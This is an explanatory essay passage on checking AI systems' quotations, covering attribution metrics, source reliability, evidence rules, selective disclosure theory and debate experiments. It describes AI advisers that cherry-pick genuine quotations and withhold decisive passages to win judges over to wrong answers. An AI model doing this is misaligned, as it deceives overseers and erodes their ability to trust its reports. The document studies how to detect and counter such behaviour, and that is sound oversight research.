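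The annotators never judged whether the source was right. If the passage had wrongly given Harrison's year of birth as 1940, the statement that he was 28 would have been attributable to it, and false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other measures, which they say are needed alongside AIS to assess whether a statement is factual. This division of work is sensible because annotators can often tell what a page asserts without being experts on its subject. But it means that a high AIS score is not evidence that the sources were reliable.

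The test also works better on one GopherCite answer than on the other. "According to the Red Bull page, drinking Red Bull gives you wings" sounds wrong, because the page only reports a slogan. "According to *Fahrenheit 451*, firemen burn houses that contain books" sounds fine, because people also use "according to" for what happens in a story. A careful annotator would still fail the answer for not saying that this is fiction. The answer would have been true if GopherCite had written "In the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, they burn them".

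### What can be wrong with the source

Some sources, like the mislabelled velorin report, are wrong from the day they appear. The trial's raw data or a published correction might reveal the mistake.

An *outdated* source was correct when it was written. Suppose a 2019 guideline recommends velorin as the first treatment for high blood pressure, and the 2025 edition withdraws the advice. The 2019 sentence still accurately records the recommendation at the time, but an answer written in 2026 that quotes it to show that velorin "is the recommended first treatment" is false. The overseer can usually find this problem more easily than an error in the source, by checking the date and searching for a newer edition.

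The AIS definition specifies a time for the claim but not for the source. The claim needs a time because a statement such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" can be false in one year and true in a later one. But an annotator who sees an undated paragraph from the 2019 guideline could reasonably affirm that, according to this paragraph, velorin is the recommended first treatment.

A source may also *report another's view*. Suppose a newspaper writes, "The manufacturer says that velorin prevents strokes." If the manufacturer did say so, the newspaper's sentence is true even if the drug is useless. An AI system that quotes only the words "velorin prevents strokes" will pass a quotation check but make the newspaper look like the authority for the claim. If the system quotes the whole sentence, the reader can see the same gap between quotation and claim as in the Red Bull answer. Either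 way, support for the claim depends on the manufacturer's reliability rather than the newspaper's.

The system could instead claim only that the manufacturer says velorin prevents strokes, which the newspaper's sentence entails. But an overseer deciding whether patients should take the drug wants to know whether it works, and has learned only that a company with access to the trials says it does.

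### Is evidence of evidence evidence?

Readers often learn from a quotation that evidence exists somewhere else, as when a press report mentions a trial or a review article summarises twenty studies. Philosophers have debated whether this gives the reader evidence for the claim itself. Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, trace the debate to Richard Feldman's 2007 essay on religious disagreement, where he wrote that "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P." In their example, a news item reports that researchers have found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent cell phone use. Readers who haven't seen the research should still become more confident of the link, other things being equal.

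Fitelson gave a counterexample to a simple version of the principle in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (2011; published in *Analysis* in 2012). He counts something as evidence for a claim if it raises the claim's probability, which is the weak relation found on the likelihood route.

Someone draws a card at random from a standard deck of 52. John knows which card it is, and an onlooker learns only that it is black. The onlooker's probabilities change as follows:

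- that the card is the ace of spades: from 1/52 to 1/26;
- that the card is an ace: from 4/52 to 2/26, both of which equal 1/13.

Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John's evidence is "the card is the ace of spades", which would prove that the card is an ace. But the probability of an ace stays the same, because the news doubles the chance of each black ace and rules out both red ones. The onlooker therefore has evidence that John has evidence for an ace, but this gives the onlooker no evidence that the card is an ace.

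In Fitelson's second case, Joe has a full head of white hair, which is evidence that he is over 35. Being over 35 is evidence that a man is bald, but Joe's full head of hair proves that he isn't.

Tal and Comesaña reply that the card case counts only against a version of the principle about one particular piece of evidence. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John knows it is the ace of spades, but not that he has some proof that it is an ace, since the chance of that is the same before (4/52) and after (2/26). Feldman's slogan is about whether any evidence exists, so the card case does not count against it.

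Roche (2014), in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, changed the case so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. The onlooker's news now doubles the chance that John has proof of an ace, but the chance of an ace stays at 1/13. Tal and Comesaña answer that what matters is whether there is a truth that would prove the card is an ace, not whether John has that proof, and the news doesn't change the chance that there is such a truth.

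Roche also identified a condition under which the inference is safe. Let X be the report, Y the statement that the evidence exists, and Z the claim. If X raises the probability of Y, and Y raises the probability of Z, then X raises the probability of Z as long as

P(Z | X and Y) ≥ P(Z | Y), and P(Z | X and not Y) ≥ P(Z | not Y).

The condition requires that, once we know whether the evidence exists, the report itself must not count against the claim. Fitelson's card case violates this condition when the evidence doesn't exist. If the card is not the ace of spades, the chance that it is an ace is 3/51, or about 6%. If we also know that the card is black, the chance falls to 1/25, or 4%.

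Even Tal and Comesaña's preferred version needs a further restriction. Suppose someone learns that "there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it did not rain." This guarantees that there is evidence for rain, but also that it did not rain. Tal and Comesaña therefore add a condition to exclude *defeaters*, information that cancels the force of a piece of evidence when added to it. Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, argues that the repaired principle is also false. McCutcheon (2019), in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks that Moretti's and Roche's objections fail, but offers one of his own.

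An overseer doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on the wording. In an ordinary case, a report that evidence exists does make the claim likelier, though usually by less than the evidence itself would. In the earlier calculation, a positive trial raised the probability that velorin works from 50% to 80%. Suppose the overseer has only a newspaper's account of the trial and is 90% sure that it is accurate. If it is inaccurate, the overseer has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. The probability is then

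0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%.

Defeaters, which are facts that undermine the quoted evidence, are the greater worry because the answer may leave them out. Suppose a review article says, "A 2019 trial found that velorin prevents strokes. The investigators withdrew this result in 2021." An answer that quotes only the first sentence would pass a quotation check and give the reader reason to think there is evidence that velorin prevents strokes, even though the second sentence removes that reason.

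### How American courts keep the questions apart

Courts face a similar problem when a party wants to use a document to prove something. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in U.S. federal courts, address the parts of this problem in separate rules. Rule 401, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), sets a low bar for relevance. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which is close to Fitelson's definition. But a relevant document must still satisfy the other rules.

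Rule 901, in the United States Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), covers authentication. It requires the party that offers an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. If a lawyer offers a letter from velorin's manufacturer, a witness might testify that the manufacturer sent it. That testimony is not evidence that the letter is accurate.

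A quotation check is narrower still, because it compares the words with a stored copy and doesn't test where the copy came from. It also isn't entirely clear what authentication covers. Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, treats it as an open question which facts the party offering the evidence has to support. He also responds to the objection that what he calls the descriptive interpretation lets the party decide what to claim about its own evidence. Whoever labels the documents for a quotation check has the same freedom, and a program will search a file labeled "trial report" even if it isn't one.

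Rule 106 covers completeness. Suppose a prosecutor reads out one sentence of a manager's email, "I approved the payment", and omits the next, "The auditor had told me in writing that it was legal." The defence can require the prosecutor to introduce the rest at once if fairness calls for it, and since December 2023 it can do so even over a hearsay objection. This protection depends on an opponent who has read the whole email, which a person reading an AI system's answer alone doesn't have.

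Under Rules 801 and 802, courts exclude *hearsay* unless an exception applies. Hearsay is a statement that somebody made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts, so the same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another. A Red Bull advertisement would be hearsay if a lawyer used it to prove that the drink gives people wings, but not if the lawyer used it to prove that the company used a certain slogan. Rule 801 also limits "statements" to what a person intended as an assertion, so a novelist's line about firemen who burn houses would not count as a statement about real firemen.

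Some hearsay exceptions require separate proof that a source is reliable. Under Rule 803(18), a party can use a passage from a medical textbook to prove that the passage is true only if an expert witness relies on it or is asked about it on cross-examination. The party must also show that the book is a reliable authority, for instance through an expert's testimony. Even then, the lawyer may read the passage aloud but may not introduce the book as an exhibit.

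Other hearsay exceptions are easier to meet. For a document written before 1998, authentication is enough to overcome the hearsay objection. But admissibility rules only determine what a jury may consider. The jury can still disbelieve an old letter, and the other side can bring evidence against it. A statement that a judge excludes as hearsay, meanwhile, may well be true.

The hearsay rules will soon put more weight on cross-examination. Currently, a witness's earlier statement that contradicts their testimony can count as proof of what it asserts only if they made it under penalty of perjury, an exemption the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules called "very limited" in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). A Supreme Court order (2026) removes the perjury requirement from 1 December 2026, unless Congress intervenes, but the witness must still testify and face cross-examination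 about the statement. An overseer can rarely question whoever wrote a quoted page, so they must find some other reason to trust it.

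## Why can genuine quotations mislead when an interested party picks them?

Someone who wants a claim accepted can search a large body of text and quote only the passages that support it. Even if each quotation is accurate, in context and true, together they can provide almost no evidence for the claim, because the same search would probably have found equally good quotations if the claim were false.

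Genuine quotations can mislead even when whoever picks them acts in good faith. GopherCite wrote its answer first, then selected a quotation to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. A company that sells velorin selects favourable evidence deliberately, and so might an AI system that gains from having its answers accepted. Here, *advocate* means whoever picks the quotations, with or without a motive.

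### Three passages out of twenty

Suppose that twenty passages bear on the claim that velorin prevents strokes. Each of them favours the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the others. The reader starts at even odds and then sees three passages, all favourable. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(reader sees this | claim true) / P(reader sees this | claim false)

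The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, and it depends on how the passages reached the reader. If the reader drew three of the twenty at random, the ratio is

0.7³ / 0.3³ = 0.343 / 0.027 ≈ 12.7,

and the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to about 93%.

Now suppose that an advocate read all twenty passages and picked three favourable ones. The reader will see three favourable passages whenever at least three exist. If the claim is true, that is practically certain. If the claim is false, the advocate fails only when two or fewer of the twenty are favourable, which has probability

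0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ + 190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸ ≈ 0.035.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.965, or about 1.04, so the reader's confidence should rise from 50% to 51%. The same three passages could be quoted, word for word, in both cases.

More quotations help, but much less than a reader would expect from their number. The table is based on the assumption that the advocate shows a fixed number of favourable passages whenever that many exist.

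| Favourable passages shown | Likelihood ratio if drawn at random | Likelihood ratio if picked from twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 69 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 879 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 4,784 | 20 |

The size of the pool matters as much as the number of passages shown. Three favourable passages from a pool of three are worth 12.7, because the advocate had no others to leave out. They are worth 5.1 from a pool of five and only 1.6 from a pool of ten. A system that can search the web has a pool far larger than twenty, so three picked passages of this kind would be worth nothing measurable.

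Even when a quoted sentence entails the claim it supports, the way it was picked can change how likely it is to be true. Suppose that a hundred textbooks each state whether velorin prevents strokes, and each has an independent 2% chance of getting it wrong. If a textbook drawn at random says that velorin works, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.02, or 49. But if velorin doesn't work, an advocate who claims it does needs only one textbook with the error, and the chance that at least one of the hundred has it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The same sentence from an advocate who searched all hundred therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. An overseer who rates a source as 98% reliable should also ask whether the advocate chose it from many others.

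### The rule behind the choice

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a "clever arguer" selling a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave some out. If each true statement is evidence, the arguer can seemingly make a listener believe anything, given enough facts to choose from.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. He points out that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker reported those flips. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, each head doubles the odds and the probability is 8/9, or 89%. If the speaker reports three heads whenever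 there are at least three, it is about 59%. If the speaker reports every head, then the other seven flips were tails, and it is 1/17, or 6%.

The *requirement of total evidence* resolves the puzzle. Under this principle, which Yudkowsky takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a person's probabilities should take account of everything they know. A reader of the three velorin passages knows that the passages exist and also that an advocate chose to show them. Ignoring the second fact raises the figure from 1.04 to 12.7. The reader has to allow for not having seen the other seventeen passages, but does not have to read them.

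In a reply to a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a listener's belief should rise with each new point an advocate makes, then drop sharply when the advocate stops, because the listener now knows that there are no more points to come. Suppose that velorin's advocate may quote as many of the twenty passages as they like, and quotes eight. After the eighth, the reader knows that at least eight are favourable, and should put the probability at 81%. When the advocate stops there, the reader can infer that the other twelve are unfavourable. The odds fall to (3/7)⁴, about 1 to 30, and the probability to 3%. If the advocate were limited to three quotations, the reader would learn nothing from their stopping at three.

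For the same reason, a weak quotation can count against the claim it favours. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* derives this result for a reader who estimates an average from censored data, and suggests that offering less than the best evidence may backfire. If the manufacturer's best quotation about velorin is a letter from a satisfied patient, a reader who expected a trial result has reason to doubt that a good trial result exists.

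None of this justifies ignoring an advocate altogether. The blogger dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that nobody with ordinary resources can build a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case is still some evidence. The eight and ten passages in the table have value for the same reason. Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments as filtered. Somebody who already knows the best points on their own side has no reason to assume that the other side has left out new ones.

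### How a sceptical reader can force disclosure

Economists have studied a sender who can omit evidence but not falsify it, as when a law forbids false advertising. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman, writing on warranties, and Paul Milgrom found that the sender will disclose everything if the reader is sceptical enough.

Suppose a manufacturer has run one trial of a drug. Doctors know the trial took place, but only the manufacturer knows the result, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). The manufacturer can publish the result or withhold it, and wants doctors to think as well of the drug as possible.

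If doctors assumed that a silent manufacturer had an average drug, a 3, then a manufacturer with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Doctors would then realise that silence meant a 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so a manufacturer with a 3 would publish too. Silence would then mean a 1 or 2, averaging 1.5, so a manufacturer with a 2 would publish. Only a manufacturer with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and doctors would correctly take its silence to mean a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

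Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman who holds any number of facts and may describe them vaguely but not falsely. The salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate of the product at least as high as full disclosure would. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the buyer's estimates can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, they are never too high either, and the salesman has in effect disclosed everything relevant. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

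An overseer could try the same approach with an AI system by announcing that any passage the system doesn't quote will count as unfavourable. If the overseer knows there are twenty passages and sets no limit on quoting, the system's best move is to quote every favourable one, and the overseer can subtract to find how many are unfavourable.

### Where the argument breaks down

The first difficulty is that space is limited. Milgrom also analyses a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* facts, and shows that there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer correctly assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, but never learns how bad the unreported facts are. A reader given three quotations from twenty passages is in the same position. A reader who reasons correctly moves to 51% and stays there, because they can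 discount the quotations but can't recover the passages that the advocate left out.

Readers also may not know what evidence the sender holds. Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding and so can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Checking a quotation does not verify that statement. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. In the case Dye studied, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none.

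The drug example shows what this does to unravelling. Suppose there is now a 50% chance that the manufacturer never ran a trial, whatever the drug's quality, and it can't prove that it didn't. A silent manufacturer may have nothing to publish, in which case the drug is average, a 3, as far as anyone knows. The process stops with scores of 3, 4 and 5 published and scores of 1 and 2 hidden. Doctors should then value the drug of a silent manufacturer at

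(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8 / 0.7 ≈ 2.6.

A manufacturer with a 3 still does better by publishing. If one with a 1 doesn't publish, the doctors take it for a 2.6, even though they reason correctly.

Someone reading an AI system's output usually can't tell whether the system found no contrary passages or found ten and dropped them. Even if it quotes a few, it may have left out others. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), when readers can't tell how much data a sender had, the sender does best, roughly speaking, by claiming that things are better than they are and then disclosing the mix of data readers would expect if the claim were true.

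In the velorin example, that mix is 70% favourable. Suppose only 7 of the 20 passages favour the claim. The advocate can quote those 7 along with 3 of the unfavourable ones. A reader who took these for a fair sample of ten would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by (7/3)⁴, about 30. A reader who saw all 20 would multiply the odds against it by (7/3)⁶, about 161.

Even readers who know exactly how the sender selects may not be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting about what the senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback on how they had done. Senders anticipated this fairly accurately, and those who expected receivers to be too trusting withheld more.

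That game tested silence, whereas selective quotation discloses some of the evidence. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to selective quotation, pairing 414 students as senders and receivers. In each round, an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one, while the letter D appeared on 10% and 45%. The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn at random, and could show the receiver at most one or at most three of them, depending on the session. The receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red. Receivers did best by being accurate, while senders earned more the higher the stated probability, whatever the urn's colour.

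When the sender had drawn a single ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives (45/55). When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, the average estimate was 64%. If every sender had shown their best ball, the right answer would have been about 50%, because fifty draws from a yellow urn almost always include an A. The right answer was a little higher in practice because a minority of senders declined to show their best balls when the urn was yellow. These senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, earned less as a result.

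Receivers therefore understood selection but corrected too little for it. For balls of a given average grade, a pool of fifty lowered their guesses by 17 points when senders could show one ball and by 28 when senders could show three. An ideal response to the same senders would have lowered the guesses by 26 and 43 points, so receivers made about two-thirds of the right correction in both cases. They were students who knew the size of the pool, had the urns' contents in front of them and had already played fifteen rounds before those used in the analysis. Readers of an AI system's answer have none of these advantages.

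The experiment also casts doubt on the remedy of requiring a set number of quotations. With pools of fifty balls, senders who could show three filled 97% of the places, and those who could show one always did, so forcing them to fill every place would have changed almost nothing. Requiring an AI system to attach three quotations to every claim would do equally little about selection, since it could easily find three.

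### Proving presence and proving absence

For some claims, it doesn't matter who found the quotation or what they left out. If the claim is that a guideline warns against velorin in pregnancy, the sentence with the warning is enough to verify it, provided that the sentence means in context what it appears to mean.

Genuine quotations from the guideline, however many, cannot show that it contains no such warning, because the warning could be in an unquoted passage. One passage is enough to prove that a text contains something, but proving that nothing in it contradicts a claim requires reading the whole text.

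A passage can report the result of a search, such as "We found no trials in which velorin caused harm" in a review article. This is useful, but the reader is then relying on the reviewers' search, and whether that search can be trusted is a question of source reliability.

Many claims that look positive also imply that something is absent. "Velorin is the recommended first treatment" implies that no newer edition has withdrawn the advice. Saying that a quotation is in context partly means that no nearby sentence reverses its meaning. An overseer can check the nearby sentences in a minute, and a program can search one document for a word, but nobody can read a whole literature to check one answer.

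Finding a contradiction, however, requires only one passage. This suggests giving the job to somebody who wants to find it.

### What an opponent adds

Courts hear from opposing sides because each side picks the evidence that favors it. As Yudkowsky describes the theory, one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. He thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but less so when it has many sides.

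Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, give a more qualified answer. A well-informed decision-maker who sees through the parties' strategies may not need them to compete, because scepticism is enough. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition does not generally bring out all the relevant information. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and sophistication. The degree of opposition matters for AI systems because two copies of one model might both benefit from omitting the same passage.

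In the velorin example, adding an opponent who can also quote only three passages doesn't help establish whether the claim is true. Both sides can find three passages as long as at least three of the twenty favour the claim and at least three oppose it. By symmetry, this is as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The opponent does protect a naive reader. Someone who treated the advocate's three passages as a random sample would have multiplied the odds by 12.7, and the opponent's three divide them by 12.7 again. This returns the reader to 50%, no longer misled but no better informed about whether the claim is true. By contrast, if 14 of the 20 passages favoured the claim, a curious inquirer who read them all would have odds of 879 to 1.

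The reader needs to know the proportion, 14 to 6, which equal numbers of quotations hide. Equal numbers can even lead a naive reader away from the right answer. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which two advocates argue over a number that the reader estimates by averaging the observations shown. One-fifth of all observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. If the reader sees equally many of each, the average comes to 6.5, even though every observation is genuine and both sides are represented.

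Cao and Sun propose giving the two sides equal opportunities instead of equal displays. An institution assigns a slot to each observation before anyone knows its value, and if an advocate withholds an observation, its slot stays empty. The first advocate then fills about a fifth of its slots and the second about four-fifths, so the display is one-fifth 9s and the average is 5. With the twenty velorin passages, an overseer could assign ten to each side. If 14 favour the claim and seven of these go to each side, the advocate shows seven and the opponent three, and the reader sees the correct 70%. But the overseer has to fix the list of passages beforehand, which is impossible when the systems find their own sources. An overseer with such a list could also skip the advocates and draw a few passages at random.

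An opponent is much more useful when a single passage can decide the question. Suppose that a false claim has a refuting passage somewhere 90% of the time and that a true claim never has one. An opponent who looks for it finds it 80% of the time. If the opponent produces the passage, the claim is false. If the claim is false, the opponent comes back with nothing with probability

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28,

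whereas if the claim is true, this is certain. The opponent's silence therefore multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6, and raises an even chance to 78%. No number of favourable quotations from the advocate could provide this, because what counts is that someone with a motive searched for a contradiction and failed. The calculation needs that motive as well as the skill. Silence from an opponent who didn't search leaves the odds where they were.

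A perfect searcher would raise the factor to 10 at most, because one false claim in ten has no refuting passage. A second opponent who also finds 80% of refutations, independently of the first, would raise the factor from 3.6 to about 7.4. A copy of the first opponent that misses the same passages would leave it at 3.6.

*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a method that relies on this advantage. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper draws an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge with limited time can verify a single adviser's answer if it has a short proof. This covers the class of problems known as NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most experts believe is much larger.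 Claims of absence show why a second debater might help so much. If one system claims that nothing in the library contradicts its answer, the other can name a document, and the judge reads only that document. Experiments have since tested how well real judges do, but the theory assumes that a refutation exists, that the opponent finds it, and that the judge recognises it. The velorin calculation used numerical values for the first two conditions and assumed that the third was met.

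The third assumption can fail because the opponent also chooses what to quote. An opponent can seem to refute a true claim by quoting out of context or from a faulty source. Suppose this is possible for 20% of true claims, and the judge can't tell these refutations from real ones. A refuting passage then no longer proves the claim false. It divides the odds that the claim is true by 0.72 / 0.20, or 3.6, while the opponent's silence multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.28, or 2.9. The first adviser needs a chance to reply with the missing context, and the judge needs to see enough of the source to tell who is right.

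Opponents can also attack a case without producing any contrary passage. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which one party questions the other to persuade the judge that the other has withheld something relevant. They find that, without appropriate safeguards, adding this questioning makes the court's decisions worse. An opponent can always allege selective quotation, and the allegation is often true, so an overseer learns more from an opponent who produces the missing passage than from one who only insists that it exists.

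## How much do verified quotations help a judge who cannot read the source?

Verified quotations help a good deal when two opposing advisers choose them, and much less when a single adviser does. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a judge who hasn't read a short story answers a question about it, using what advisers who have read it say and quote.

### One adviser or two

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment, with AI advisers and both AI and human judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and covered science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. For each question, the judge chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting.

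In *consultancy*, one adviser (the consultant) argues for an answer over three rounds and takes questions between rounds. The consultant argued for the right answer in about half the consultancies and the wrong answer in the rest. In debate, as in the previous section, two advisers argue for opposing answers. Both formats had a 900-word limit, so debates did not give the judge more to read.

Advisers tagged their quotations, and a program searched the story for each one, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It labelled the quotation "verified" if it found the words and "unverified" if it didn't. An adviser could therefore turn a character's question, "He's a spy?", into the statement "He's a spy." and still get the verified label. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

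| Set-up | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. The 60% for people without an adviser comes from a separate batch of questions, so it can be compared only approximately with the figures below it.

Advisers could quote in both consultancy and debate, so the gap between those two rows measures the effect of adding a second adviser, not the effect of checking quotations. For AI judges, most of the improvement came from the second adviser. With one adviser and verified quotations, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, whereas AI judges that could read the story reached 92.5%. The advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which is several generations old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems.

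### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested what the quotations contributed by having advisers only quote, only argue, or do both. GPT-4-Turbo was adviser and judge. In both consultancy and debate, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Without quotations, an adviser with the wrong answer could lie more easily. But letting advisers add their own words to the quotations also helped the wrong side.

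*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a genuine quotation used to defend a wrong answer. The question is what mainly concerns an alien ship that has trapped some people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters. The writers defending the two answers both quoted the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer explained that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine and doesn't mention bounty hunters, but a judge who hasn't read the story may find the explanation plausible. In the next round, another writer quoted the ship as saying that its masters "merely wish to question and examine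 you", which counts against the claim that they are bounty hunters.

That study was the second of two in which human writers produced the arguments and human judges had limited time with the story. In the first, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds per question. On about half of the questions, those for which the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, the workers scored:

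- 68.0% with the story alone;
- 73.3% with the story and short passages that the writers had selected for each answer;
- 71.7% with the story, the selected passages and the writers' arguments.

So only the passages helped, not the arguments. The second study added rebuttals. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the passages alone and 72.2% of the time with the passages, arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. That study had no condition without the passages.

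The five-point gain in the first study probably understates how much selected passages help someone who cannot read the source. The workers in that study could search the story themselves, and clicking on a passage took them to its place in the text, so the passages also helped them navigate the story. They also saw passages for both answers, as judges do in a debate.

In the first study, however, workers were more likely to choose an answer that came with more passages. Each additional passage was associated with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in how often they chose the answer when they saw no arguments, and 4.2 points when they saw arguments. An adviser who wants to persuade them therefore has a reason to include more quotations.

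### Whether the judge heeds the label

Checking quotations doesn't help a judge who ignores the results, as the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did at first. To test this, the researchers relabelled one side's quotations in finished transcripts from verified to unverified, without changing the words. Under the original instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed the same whichever side they relabelled.

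They then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels more clearly and insist on verified quotations. After that, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the right side's were. The researchers wanted this response, but it means the judge will also follow a mistaken label. For example, an honest adviser may lose because the program rejects a genuine quotation over a formatting difference. The researchers also report that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even when told not to.

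Human judges saw verified quotations highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow. In a survey during the project, 81% of the 16 who replied said they mostly relied on quotations to decide.

Khan and colleagues state that their results hold only where advisers can offer verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is correct, and a judge who has never read the real story could not tell. Their comparison of quotations with arguments supports this.

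### What the judge never sees

Human judges in the main experiment gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The researchers read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories to work out why.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar, earlier analysis for human advisers, most of whom came from New York University's debate team. It also used QuALITY stories and highlighted genuine quotations for the judge. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

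The table gives the share of wrong verdicts that involved each cause. A verdict can have several causes.

| Cause | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence out of the consultant | 74% | n/a | 52% | n/a |
| Side with the right answer chose its evidence poorly | 13% | 67% | 20% | 46% |
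| Side with the right answer did not respond to its opponent | n/a | 26% | 0% | 21% |
| Judge overlooked or misread something | 11% | 25% | 20% | 38% |
| Right answer was hard to show by quotation | 5% | 26% | not listed | not listed |

The percentages for human advisers are rough because they come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each set-up.

In the AI consultancies, consultants defending the wrong answer often quoted genuine passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would have disproved it. The judge asked for contrary evidence and usually didn't get it. In about one consultancy in six (74% of 22%, or about 16%), the consultant won while keeping the decisive passage from the judge. Only about half of the consultants were defending the wrong answer, so about one in three of those won this way. The quotation check could not have caught them, because the passages they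 quoted were in the story.

Asking questions doesn't solve this problem, because an honest consultant who has no contrary evidence and a dishonest one who is hiding some can give the same reply.

More quotation does not mean better judgement. Human consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, against 3.5% for a pair of debaters, yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone consultant has to quote more because the judge has no other reason to believe their claims. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

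The judges in that study also gave a probability for each answer. Their score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times they asked to continue).

A judge who assigns 50% probability to each answer and stops at once scores −1. A judge who assigns 95% probability to the wrong answer scores −4.3 before any deduction for length, so the scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Consultancy judges chose the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored higher on average by assigning 50% to each answer without hearing from the consultant.

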